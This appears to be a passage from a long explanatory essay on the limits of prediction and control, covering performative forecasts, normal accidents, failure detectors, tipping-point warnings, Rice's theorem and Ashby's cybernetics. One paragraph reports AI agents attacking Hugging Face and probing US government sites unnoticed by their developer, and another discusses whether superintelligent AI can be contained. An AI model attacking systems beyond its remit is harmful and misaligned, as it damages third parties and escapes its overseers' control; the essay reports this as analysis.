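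Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, claims that no AI system can, in general, compute how far ahead it can predict a chaotic system. Ganguly sketches the proof rather than giving it in full, and the claim rules out only a method that would work in every possible environment. Meteorologists still estimate how far ahead their models can predict, using past errors and simulations.

### Public forecasts that remain true

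In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because people would act on an authoritative forecast and so change the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1954 with *The Predictability of Social Events*, which studied published price forecasts. Herbert Simon replied the same year with a study of election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the one who is behind. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon all concluded that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome responds continuously to it.

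Suppose an agency publishes the chance f that a struggling bank will fail this year. Some customers react by withdrawing their money, and the real chance becomes

R(f) = 0.3 + 0.5f.

If the agency publishes a forecast f, the real chance of failure is 0.3 + 0.5f. A forecast of 30% is too low, because the real chance is then 45%, and a forecast of 90% is too high, because the real chance is then 75%. The forecast is correct only when f = 0.3 + 0.5f, which gives f = 0.6, or 60%.

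The general case can be proved with a graph of the outcome R(f) against the forecast f, both running from 0 to 1. A forecast is correct wherever the curve meets the diagonal line on which the outcome equals the forecast. Because outcomes stay between 0 and 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no forecast that stays correct once published. Suppose the government rescues a bank whenever the published chance of failure is 50% or more, and the real chance of failure is 10% with a rescue and 70% without one. Every forecast below 50% is then too low, and every forecast of 50% or more is too high.

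Morgenstern's own example was a chase from a story by Arthur Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes flees London on a train to Dover that stops only at Canterbury, and Professor Moriarty pursues him. Moriarty wants to get off where Holmes does, and Holmes wants to avoid him. If both men hear a prediction that Holmes will get off at Dover, Moriarty will go to Dover and Holmes will get off at Canterbury, making the prediction false. Predicting that Holmes will get off at Canterbury fails in the same way.

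A probability forecast can still be correct in this case. Von Neumann and Morgenstern later assigned a value to each possible result of the chase and calculated that Holmes should get off at Canterbury and Moriarty should go to Dover, each with a probability of 60%. If both men choose at random with these odds, neither can gain by changing his plan, so announcing the odds does not make them wrong.

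Even if a correct public forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know R, which depends on how far people believe her. If the bank's customers react only half as strongly as the agency assumes, the real chance of failure is 0.3 + 0.25f. The correct forecast is then 40%, and publishing 60% leads to a 45% chance of failure. In Palacio-Vera's model, some people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. If there are enough of them, a correct public forecast is possible even when the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe her.

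The economist J. S. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a further difficulty in a model of a whole economy trading under uncertainty. A statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to applicants its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default. The paper calls a model performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that results from the first model's use. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error when each is judged on the data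 that results from its own use.

In the bank example, the stable forecast is 60%, but the optimal one is 100%. If p is the real chance of failure, 0.3 + 0.5f, the expected Brier score (f − p)² + p(1 − p) simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1f. The score is 0.24 at f = 0.6 and falls to its minimum of 0.20, the best possible, at f = 1. If the agency announces that the bank is certain to fail, the real chance rises to 80%. The forecast overstates the risk, but the outcome becomes so much easier to predict that the score still improves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

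The Brier score therefore no longer rewards honest forecasts when the forecast affects the outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* raises this problem for AI forecasters. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson discuss a remedy in which training ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome. In the bank example, each adjustment would then move f towards the current value of p, until both reached 0.6.

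Developers often deal with changing data by retraining their models. Suppose the agency starts with a forecast of 0 and each year publishes the previous year's failure rate among many similar banks. Its forecasts are 0, 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, and the gap to 0.6 halves each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the model, β limits how fast the slope of the error function changes with the data, and γ is the minimum curvature of that function. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining gap by at most εβ/γ. For a squared error, β and γ are equal, and in the bank example ε is 0.5, so the gap halves each round.

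When people respond more strongly to a forecast, retraining can fail to find a correct forecast even though one exists. Suppose a navigation service predicts congestion on a road as a number f between 0 and 1, and drivers react to the forecast so strongly that the actual congestion is 1 − f. A forecast of 0.5 would be correct. But if the service starts by forecasting 0.3, congestion will be 0.7. If it then retrains and forecasts 0.7, congestion will be 0.3, and the forecasts will alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

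*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives conditions under which retraining converges when several forecasters influence the same data, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports related results for language models. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) removes the requirement that outcomes respond smoothly. His method corrects a forecasting rule after each outcome, saves every version, and then picks one at random for each new forecast. The method works even when R is unknown.

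If the government rescues banks whose forecast chance of failure reaches 50%, a forecaster could randomly give 49% two-thirds of the time and 51% one-third of the time. On average, half of the banks would fail, which nearly matches the average forecast. However, 70% of the banks given a 49% forecast would fail, compared with only 10% of those given 51%. Perdomo's guarantee for cases like this covers only checks that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, so anyone who separates the two groups will find the error.

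He also proved that a performative forecast can be perfectly calibrated and yet explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, a bank's customers might trust the agency so completely that the bank's chance of failure always equals the published figure. A forecast of 50% would then be correct but would give no indication of whether the bank will fail. A forecast of 0% would also be correct, and the bank would survive.

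Evidence about how people respond to real forecasts is much thinner than the theory. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on real initial data but assumed a model of how people would react. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2023 evaluation of a Wisconsin system that warns schools which pupils are likely to drop out. If the warnings work, they should make some of the predictions wrong by preventing dropouts. The evaluation found that the system may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but it could not rule out that the system had no effect. For polls, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies differ on how strongly voters move towards leading or trailing parties.

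Evidence is lacking partly because few datasets record which forecast people saw. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows that researchers can sometimes estimate a forecast's effect from past data, but only if the forecasts were recorded. Estimating the effect is easier if the forecasts varied partly at random.

### Whether more computing makes the world less predictable

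Some sceptics of forecasting argue that adding computing power makes prediction harder, because computers are part of the world and make it more complex. Wolpert's theorems give this claim some support. Every new device adds its own answers to what there is to predict, and it cannot infer those answers itself. In any group of independent devices, at most one can infer all the others. But most forecasters don't need to know the output of every computer, and the theorems don't imply that elections or prices become harder to predict as the number of computers grows.

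The claim is more plausible for contests. If Moriarty buys a better computer to predict Holmes, Holmes has more reason to choose his station at random. Something similar may happen in financial markets, where a trading firm loses money if rivals can predict its orders. AI forecasters could also make markets less stable if they make the same errors, since many users would then react in the same direction at once.

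In the bank example, a published forecast can make failure either harder or easier to predict. Suppose the chance of failure is 30% without a published forecast. The best possible expected Brier score is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An honest public forecast of 60% raises that score to 0.24, so the bank becomes harder to predict. If the agency instead announces certain failure, the real chance becomes 80%. This announcement does harm but makes the bank easier to predict, because an outsider who knows the real chance can expect a score of 0.16.

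In *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market*, Colbaugh, Glass and Ormerod (2009) analysed data from an artificial music market in which participants could be influenced by one another's choices. Social influence made the most popular songs harder to predict before the market opened, but Colbaugh and colleagues argue that it can make them easier to predict soon afterwards, because early leads tend to last. This evidence is indirect, and the experiment did not vary how much computing power anyone had.

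Weather forecasting is a counterexample to the general claim that computing makes prediction harder. Meteorologists have vastly more computing power than in the 1960s and can forecast much further ahead, because the atmosphere hardly responds to their calculations. Computing can make prediction harder only where it changes what happens, and even there it may improve accuracy more than the disturbance reduces it. Researchers could test this in markets and elections by publishing an AI system's forecasts for a random half of a set of similar events and checking whether independent forecasters did worse on that half.

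## Detecting failures in complex systems

Operators who cannot predict a failure may still hope to detect it in time to act. Power stations have alarms, and data centres run programs that monitor other programs. But an accident can come from a combination of faults that nobody thought to look for, and most alarms for a very rare event are false. There is also a proof that no program can check every other program for harmful behaviour.

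### Normal accidents

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. He summarises the argument in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers and operators did not expect, as in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. A system is tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads quickly and there is little slack to absorb it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher.

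The argument runs as follows:

1. Any part of a system can fail, including the equipment, the procedures, the operators and the safeguards.
2. In an interactively complex system, several small failures can combine in a way that nobody anticipated, defeating the safeguards and confusing the operators.
3. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failures spread before anyone understands them.
4. Such a system will therefore have an accident sooner or later, though perhaps very rarely.

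Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one failure alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of water, which made matters worse. Over half of the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

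Nobody looks for such combinations in advance because there are too many. Fifty minor faults in a plant at a given moment form 1,225 pairs and 230,300 groups of four. Engineers could review the pairs, but not every group of four, especially as the list of faults changes from week to week.

Perrow's own review of famous disasters limits how much the theory explains. He concludes that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents, because each involved large, avoidable mistakes by people. He also concedes that the year 2000 computer problem showed the world to be less tightly coupled than many had thought, since many systems failed but the failures stayed isolated. The theory is also hard to refute, because the prediction that an accident will happen "sooner or later" is compatible with any safety record.

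Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, tested part of Perrow's theory on 70 US petroleum refineries between 1993 and 1997. He found a statistically significant relationship between the resources available to a refinery and its record of accidental releases of hazardous substances. He suggests that tight coupling may come from budget decisions as well as the manufacturing process. If so, managers can loosen it, and his result therefore supports Perrow's account of what makes a system risky more than it supports the claim that accidents are inevitable.

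### Hidden faults in working systems

Perrow's theory concerns the rare occasions when faults combine. *How Complex Systems Fail*, by the physician Richard Cook, describes how systems keep working the rest of the time. According to Cook, a complex system always contains several hidden faults, but it keeps running because it has backups and its staff work around the problems. No single fault is enough to cause a disaster, so each looks minor at the time. Removing them all would cost too much, and it is hard to tell beforehand which ones could contribute to an accident.

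If Cook is right, finding a fault is poor evidence that a system is about to fail, because healthy systems have faults too. For example, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) report in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the space shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, some of them with backups, and that at any time over 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with potential problems unresolved. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the external tank during launch. Foam damage destroyed Columbia in 2003, but for most of those two decades, shuttles that lost foam had landed safely.

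After an accident, the relevant faults look obvious. This is hindsight bias, which Cook calls the main obstacle to investigating accidents. In an example from Perrow, US safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it had a toxic release. Afterwards they returned, decided that an accident had been waiting to happen, and fined the company. Perrow adds that investigators who find conditions A and B at the site of an accident rarely check how many plants had the same conditions without an accident.

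Cook's essay lists 18 general claims with almost no data, and some of the claims are too strong. He writes that disaster is always near and that its possibility can't be eliminated. But an organisation can eliminate some possible disasters, for example by replacing a toxic chemical with a harmless one.

### High-reliability organisations

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including two US aircraft carriers and the air traffic control system. They called these high-reliability organisations and credited their safety record to habits such as learning from near misses, keeping backups and prioritising safety at every level. Perrow's conclusion looks too pessimistic if complex, tightly coupled systems can run safely for decades.

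Dulac and colleagues reply that the organisations in these studies are not the kind Perrow had in mind. Air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it. They divided the airspace into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or cancel flights in bad weather. The researchers who studied these organisations also reported that staff knew almost everything technical about their work, which staff in an interactively complex system do not.

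But Dulac and colleagues do not accept Perrow's conclusion either, because in their view he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke loose, blocked the coolant and partly melted the core. Other remedies, such as connectors that fit together only the right way round, make a system simpler. Engineers can also limit the harm from failures they have not foreseen, just as a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without first listing every way it could sink.

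Hospitals have since widely adopted high-reliability methods, which gives some direct evidence on whether they work. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, found 11 studies published since 2016. The most encouraging followed 32 children's hospitals for three years, during which serious safety events fell from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days. Another compared 25 children's hospitals and found no significant link between how fully they had adopted the methods and the amount of serious harm, although hospitals with a stronger safety culture did better.

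The study with the largest comparison group compared 18 US veterans' facilities that had introduced the methods with 121 that had not. It found no significant difference in serious safety events. Adverse events rose slightly in the 18 facilities and fell in the others. Care may not have got worse, because staff in the 18 facilities also reported more safety events of all kinds, and an organisation that gets better at detecting failures will appear to have more of them. Morales and colleagues consider the evidence positive overall but did not assess the quality of the studies. An earlier review by the VA ESP Coordinating Center, which assesses evidence for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, rated the strength of the evidence as low. The methods seem to make people more willing to report problems, but it is not yet known whether they prevent disasters.

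### Why most alarms for rare failures are false

Suppose a detector catches 99% of failures and gives a false alarm in only 1% of healthy cases. If one case in 10,000 is a failure, a million cases contain 100 failures and 999,900 healthy cases. The detector raises

- 99 correct alarms (99% of 100), and
- 9,999 false alarms (1% of 999,900).

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, or just under 1%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer directly:

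P(failure | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098.

Catching more failures barely helps, because a detector that missed none would raise 100 correct alarms instead of 99. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000.

The detector is still informative. The chance of failure is one in 10,000 overall, about 98 times higher after an alarm, and about one in 990,000 without one. If each check costs £10 and each undetected failure costs £10,000, checking all 10,098 alarms costs about £101,000 and saves £990,000. In practice, staff who find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100 may stop checking.

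A second test can make it much more likely that an alarm is correct. If another detector with the same error rates examines only the cases that set off the first, and its mistakes are independent, about 98 failures and 100 healthy cases remain, so nearly half of the double alarms are correct. But two detectors that use the same sensor or training data tend to make the same mistakes, so the second adds much less.

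### Telling a crashed machine from a slow one

The base-rate problem arises because detectors make mistakes. Mathematicians have shown that, under some conditions, every failure detector for a network of computers must make them. Suppose one machine sends a request to another and gets no reply. The other machine may have crashed, or it may just be slow. If there is no upper limit on how long a reply can take, no amount of waiting can distinguish the two cases.

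This uncertainty matters when machines have to agree, for example on whether a bank transfer went through. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) studies machines that each start with a 0 or a 1 and must all settle on one value. Messages always arrive intact but can take any length of time, and the machines have no synchronised clocks. The paper proves that no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision if even one machine might stop without notice.

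The proof first shows that for some starting values, the outcome is not yet determined. Suppose the starting values always determined the outcome. Changing them one machine at a time leads from a start that must end in 0 to one that must end in 1, so at some step, changing a single machine's value changes the outcome. If that machine crashes before sending anything, the others never receive its value and will decide the same way in both cases, which contradicts the assumption.

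The proof then shows that unlucky delays can keep the outcome open forever, even though every message eventually arrives. If delays could not do this, there would be a moment when the outcome depended on which of two messages a particular machine handled first. If that machine fell silent, the others would have to decide without knowing the order, so the order could not have determined the outcome.

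Fischer and colleagues wrote that this result did not make the problem unsolvable in practice, and that the remedy was more realistic assumptions about timing or weaker demands on the solution. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), worked out how accurate a failure detector must be for machines to reach agreement. In the version that requires least of the detector, each crashed machine must eventually be suspected permanently by at least one working machine, and there must be at least one working machine that no other working machine suspects after some point. Such a detector can repeatedly suspect other working machines by mistake, but the machines can still reach agreement if more than half of them keep working.

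A common design uses time-outs. Each machine regularly sends the others a message to show that it is running. If machine A receives no message from machine B within a set time, it adds B to its list of suspected failures. If a message from B then arrives, A removes B from the list and waits longer next time. If B's messages can take up to three seconds and A starts with a one-second limit that doubles after each mistake, A will make at most two mistakes about B. In a network with no limit on delays, the mistakes could continue forever, but real networks usually go long enough without them for the machines to finish their task.

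Chandra and Toueg also designed their procedures so that if the detector keeps making mistakes, the machines may never reach a decision, but they will never reach conflicting ones. A system called Isis more drastically forced any suspected machine to shut down, so even a machine wrongly suspected of crashing would stop running.

### Partial failures and silent errors

In these proofs a machine either works or stops, but real machines can fail partially. Lou, Huang and Smith (2020), in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, studied 100 such failures in five widely used programs. In one case, a network fault blocked part of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of machines. ZooKeeper could no longer save changes, but another part of it kept sending the regular messages that showed it was running, so its failure detector did not detect the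 problem.

Lou and colleagues then built a tool that uses a program's own code to generate checs that perform small versions of the program's real work. In tests, the checks caught 20 of 22 real partial failures, typically within about four seconds. Much of the difficulty had therefore come from what the older detectors measured, not from a limit on detection.

Slow hardware can be hard to trace because one slow part also slows the healthy machines that depend on it. In *Fail-Slow at Scale* (2018), Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues collected 101 reports of such faults from 12 institutions. Finding the cause took from hours to months.

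Some processors give wrong answers without any sign of trouble. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) describes how engineers at Facebook traced missing files to a processor core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The same core calculated 1.1⁵² correctly. A program that used such results to work out file sizes treated some files as empty and left them out. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner et al., 2021) reports a few faulty cores per several thousand machines at Google. Because each machine has many cores, faulty ones are so rare that even an accurate test could flag more healthy cores than faulty ones. Running each calculation twice on different cores would catch most of these errors, but it would double the amount of computation.

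Failures can also go unnoticed because the people responsible are not looking for them. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that OpenAI agents had probed US government sites during the summer. The date of that disclosure gives only an upper limit on how long OpenAI took to find out. Known cases may also understate the usual delay, since they leave out any incidents that nobody has found yet.

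### Early-warning signals before tipping points

A lake can stay clear for years while fertiliser runs into it, then turn green with algae within a season. Ecologists call the point where such a system shifts to a different state a tipping point. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues reviewed evidence that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point.

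Slower recovery leaves traces in ordinary measurements. Let x be a lake's departure from its normal state, and suppose that each week

x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + noise,

where a is the share of a disturbance that remains after a week. If a is 0.5, only an eighth of a disturbance remains after three weeks. If a is 0.95, 86% of it does. At a tipping point of the usual kind, a reaches 1 and the lake no longer recovers.

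The correlation between one week's value and the next, known as the autocorrelation, is equal to a, so it rises as recovery slows. The variance V rises too. Each week the old variation shrinks by a factor of a² and the noise adds its own variance σ², so in the long run V = a²V + σ², which gives

V = σ² ÷ (1 − a²).

When the autocorrelation a rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the variance V grows nearly eightfold. Someone monitoring the lake can therefore look for rises in both without knowing the equations that govern it.

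Experiments on whole lakes show that the method can work. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011) gradually added predatory fish to one lake and left a neighbouring one alone. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. Pace, Batt and colleagues (*Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings*, 2017) fertilised two lakes and stopped fertilising one when the warning signals crossed limits set in advance. Algae in that lake soon declined, while the other had a large bloom. In both experiments, the researchers knew what kind of change to expect and which measurements to take.

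A transition can occur without these signals. A storm or a disease can push a system into a new state while autocorrelation is still low, and some systems change too fast for slower recovery to show up in the data. *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning* (Hastings and Wysham, 2010) gives examples from ecological models in which the usual signals do not appear. Short records also make the signals harder to detect. With 50 observations and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.12, so even a real rise to 0.7 may be hard to distinguish from chance.

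More erratic weather can cause a false alarm because it increases σ², and therefore the variance, even when the lake recovers as quickly as before. Studies of past collapses can also mislead. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point and selected those that had collapsed by chance. The usual signals appeared in these populations more often than they should have. A population that collapses by chance has usually had a run of bad luck, and the long drift in one direction raises both variance and autocorrelation. Researchers who study only systems that collapsed may therefore find warnings where none existed, much like Perrow's investigators, who visit only plants that have had accidents. Experiments with untreated comparison systems, like the lake studies, avoid this mistake.

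Machine learning can use more of the information in the data. In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021), Bury, Sujith and colleagues trained a neural network on data from many randomly generated mathematical models. The network can work on systems it wasn't trained on because very different systems behave alike close to a tipping point. It generally outperformed variance and autocorrelation on test models and on records of past climate and ancient seabed sediments. It also predicted what kind of transition was coming.

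Later detectors extended the approach to cases the original did not cover. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues, 2023) tests one on clusters of chick heart cells whose beating changed from a regular to an alternating rhythm. *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping* (Huang, Bathiany and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained to anticipate transitions caused by conditions changing too quickly, for which the classic signals can fail.

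Early-warning signals have performed much worse on ordinary field data. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested many methods on plankton records from lakes around the world. Most did no better than chance, and a recent machine-learning detector performed poorly. The study also found few transitions of the kind the theory describes, so the methods may have failed partly because many abrupt changes in lakes have other causes. Early-warning signals are therefore most useful where there is good reason to expect a tipping point and measurements are frequent.

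### Deciding whether a program will cause harm

For software, a more direct approach is to read the program and work out what it will do before anyone runs it. Rice's theorem limits this approach by showing that every yes-or-no question about what programs compute is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

The proof shows that an algorithm for deciding any other property would also solve the halting problem. For example, suppose an algorithm C could always detect whether a program ever prints the word *yes*. We could then use C to find out whether any program P halts, by writing a new program that runs P silently and then prints *yes*. The new program prints *yes* exactly when P halts, so checking it with C settles whether P halts.

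*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to dangerous AI. It considers a checker that takes any program and its input and decides whether running it would harm people. Given any program P, one can write another that first runs P in isolation and then does something harmful. This combined program causes harm exactly when P halts, so a checker that was always right would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The paper concludes that guaranteed containment of a superintelligent machine is impossible because it would require such a checker.

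The proof is sound, but it has little to do with intelligence, since it applies equally to whether a program will ever print *yes*. It rules out only a checker that answers correctly for every possible program. A checker can still approve the programs it can prove safe and reject all others, though it will reject some harmless ones. Linux has such a checker for small programs that users want to run inside the operating system's core. It rejects any program that it cannot show will finish and stay within its permitted memory.

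Engineers can also write a program together with a proof that it meets its specification. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of C, behaves exactly as specified. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of new methods. It assumes that the hardware works correctly, so it does not protect against a processor that returns 0 when the correct answer is 156.

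Neural networks are harder to verify because nobody writes their rules by hand. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of experimental networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, such as that a network would never give certain advice in certain situations. Each network had only 300 simple units in its hidden layers, whereas a large language model has millions. Proving that a language model won't cause harm would also require a definition of harm as precise as "never advise a left turn here". No one has such a definition, and harm also depends on what people do with the model's output.

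## Controlling what cannot be fully predicted

A cyclist cannot forecast the next gust of wind, but she stays upright by correcting each wobble as it starts. A thermostat keeps a house warm all winter without a weather forecast. Control may therefore be possible where long-range prediction is not, but a controller needs enough different responses and information often enough to choose between them.

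### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he asked how far a regulator can reduce the effects of disturbances. Suppose a greenhouse has thin walls and a heater that adds 15 degrees when on. The outside temperature takes one of six values.

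| Outside | Inside, heater off | Inside, heater on |
|--|--|--|
| 0° | 0° | 15° |
| 5° | 5° | 20° |
| 10° | 10° | 25° |
| 15° | 15° | 30° |
| 20° | 20° | 35° |
| 25° | 25° | 40° |

If the gardener never turns on the heater, the inside has six possible temperatures. If she turns it on at 10 degrees or below, only 15, 20 and 25 remain. No policy can leave fewer than three. No temperature appears twice in a column, so each heater setting produces a given inside temperature in only one kind of weather. The two settings can therefore bring at most two kinds of weather to the same temperature, so six kinds of weather need at least 6/2 = 3 inside temperatures.

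Ashby proved the general rule. With r disturbances and c responses, and no outcome repeated within a column, at least r/c outcomes remain. He called the number of possibilities variety and usually measured it in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

In the greenhouse this is log₂ 6 − log₂ 2 = log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and summed it up as "variety can destroy variety".

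He also gave a version for disturbances that are not equally likely. It uses entropy H, Shannon's measure of average uncertainty in bits. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome. If a fixed response leaves the outcome at least as uncertain as the disturbance, then

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. It is zero for a gardener who follows a fixed rule, so the limit becomes H(D) − H(R). If she sets the heater by tossing a coin, H(R|D) equals H(R), and her switching removes no uncertainty. A regulator can therefore remove no more uncertainty than the information its response carries about the disturbance.

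The law is a fact about tables, and Ashby wrote that it does not depend on experiment. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as a general truth may overlook other ways to control a system. For the greenhouse, one such way is insulation. If better walls made neighbouring pairs of outside temperatures give the same inside temperature, each column would contain every entry twice. The minimum would then fall to 6/(2 × 2) = 1.5, which rounds up to two temperatures. Ashby allowed for such repeats by subtracting a further term from the limit.

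People often quote the law without that term, as the claim that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that this is not true in general. For example, a bacterium looking for food and avoiding poisons copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

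Ashby applied the law to Hitler's control over Germany, which people commonly described as total, and wrote that it amounted to "just 1 man-power". That figure leaves out the officials and police who responded on Hitler's behalf and added their capacity to his.

### Bremermann's limit and control

The variety of a system grows exponentially with the number of its parts, while Bremermann's limit caps the information that any machine can process. Thomas Fischer recounts in *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* (2018) how Ashby connected the two in 1964. Ashby put the ceiling for the whole material universe at 10¹⁰⁰ and considered a panel of 20 by 20 lamps, which can form 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10¹²⁰. Suppose a theorist wants the rule that separates the patterns with some property from those without it. Any division of the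 patterns into two groups is a possible rule, so there are about 2 to the power 10¹²⁰ rules, and picking one out takes about 10¹²⁰ bits, which exceeds Ashby's ceiling.

Ashby returned to the idea in his journal, in entries his archive indexes under *Bremermann's limit*. In 1965 he wrote that nobody can select one possibility from more than 10 to the power 10⁴⁷. Such a selection takes about 3 × 10⁴⁷ bits, roughly what the limit allows a gram of matter to process in a second or two. In 1966 he concluded that nobody could study an arbitrary relation of "cylindrance" above 270, meaning a relation among more than 270 variables that cannot be broken down into relations among fewer.

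Later writers turned this into a limit on control. Ranulph Glanville, a design theorist, argued that the universe has too few atoms to mark each pattern of the lamps, so no controller could have the variety to match them. Fischer replies that controlling a set of states does not require going through them one by one. Someone with 400 switches can produce any pattern by sending 400 bits, one for each lamp. Fischer's computer screen has about five million pixels with 30 bits of colour each, and the computer sets all of them 60 times a second. That takes about 9 × 10⁹ bits per second, far below the limit for a gram of matter, even though the screen can show vastly more pictures than the panel has patterns.

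Glanville also wrongly assumes that a forecaster must examine every state of a system. Fischer notes that experts solve Rubik's Cube in well under 100 moves, although going through every arrangement at one per second would take about 100 times the age of the universe. Ashby's point still holds, but only for people who must choose from all conceivable rules with nothing to guide them, which engineers seldom have to do.

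### The good regulator theorem

Requisite variety sets how many responses a regulator needs, but not what it must know about the system. Conant and Ashby appear to answer that in the title of their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the title is true in the ordinary sense of its words, nobody could control a system without being able to model it, and limits on prediction would also limit control.

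In their proof, an event in the system and a response from the regulator together determine an outcome. The events have fixed probabilities. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible.

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same event, and these lead to different outcomes.
2. Shifting a little probability towards the response with the commoner outcome makes the outcomes more uneven, which lowers their entropy.
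3. The regulator was therefore not optimal after all. In an optimal one, every response to a given event must lead to the same outcome.
4. Such a regulator can drop all but one of its responses to each event and do equally well. The simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each event.

Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule a model of the system. In their sense, the gardener who turns on the heater at 10 degrees or below has a model of the weather, though she may know nothing about clouds and cannot predict tomorrow's weather.

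Critics object that this is much less than the title implies. If one response gives the same outcome whatever the system does, a rule of always giving that response counts as a model, even though it contains no information about the system. Low entropy also means only that the outcome is constant, so a regulator that keeps a greenhouse at freezing point scores as well as one that keeps it at 20 degrees. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised the first of these objections in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and proved something closer to the title. He considered a regulator that must store its observations before it learns which of many tasks it will face. If the tasks are varied enough, the regulator has to keep all the information in its observations that bears on the state of the system.

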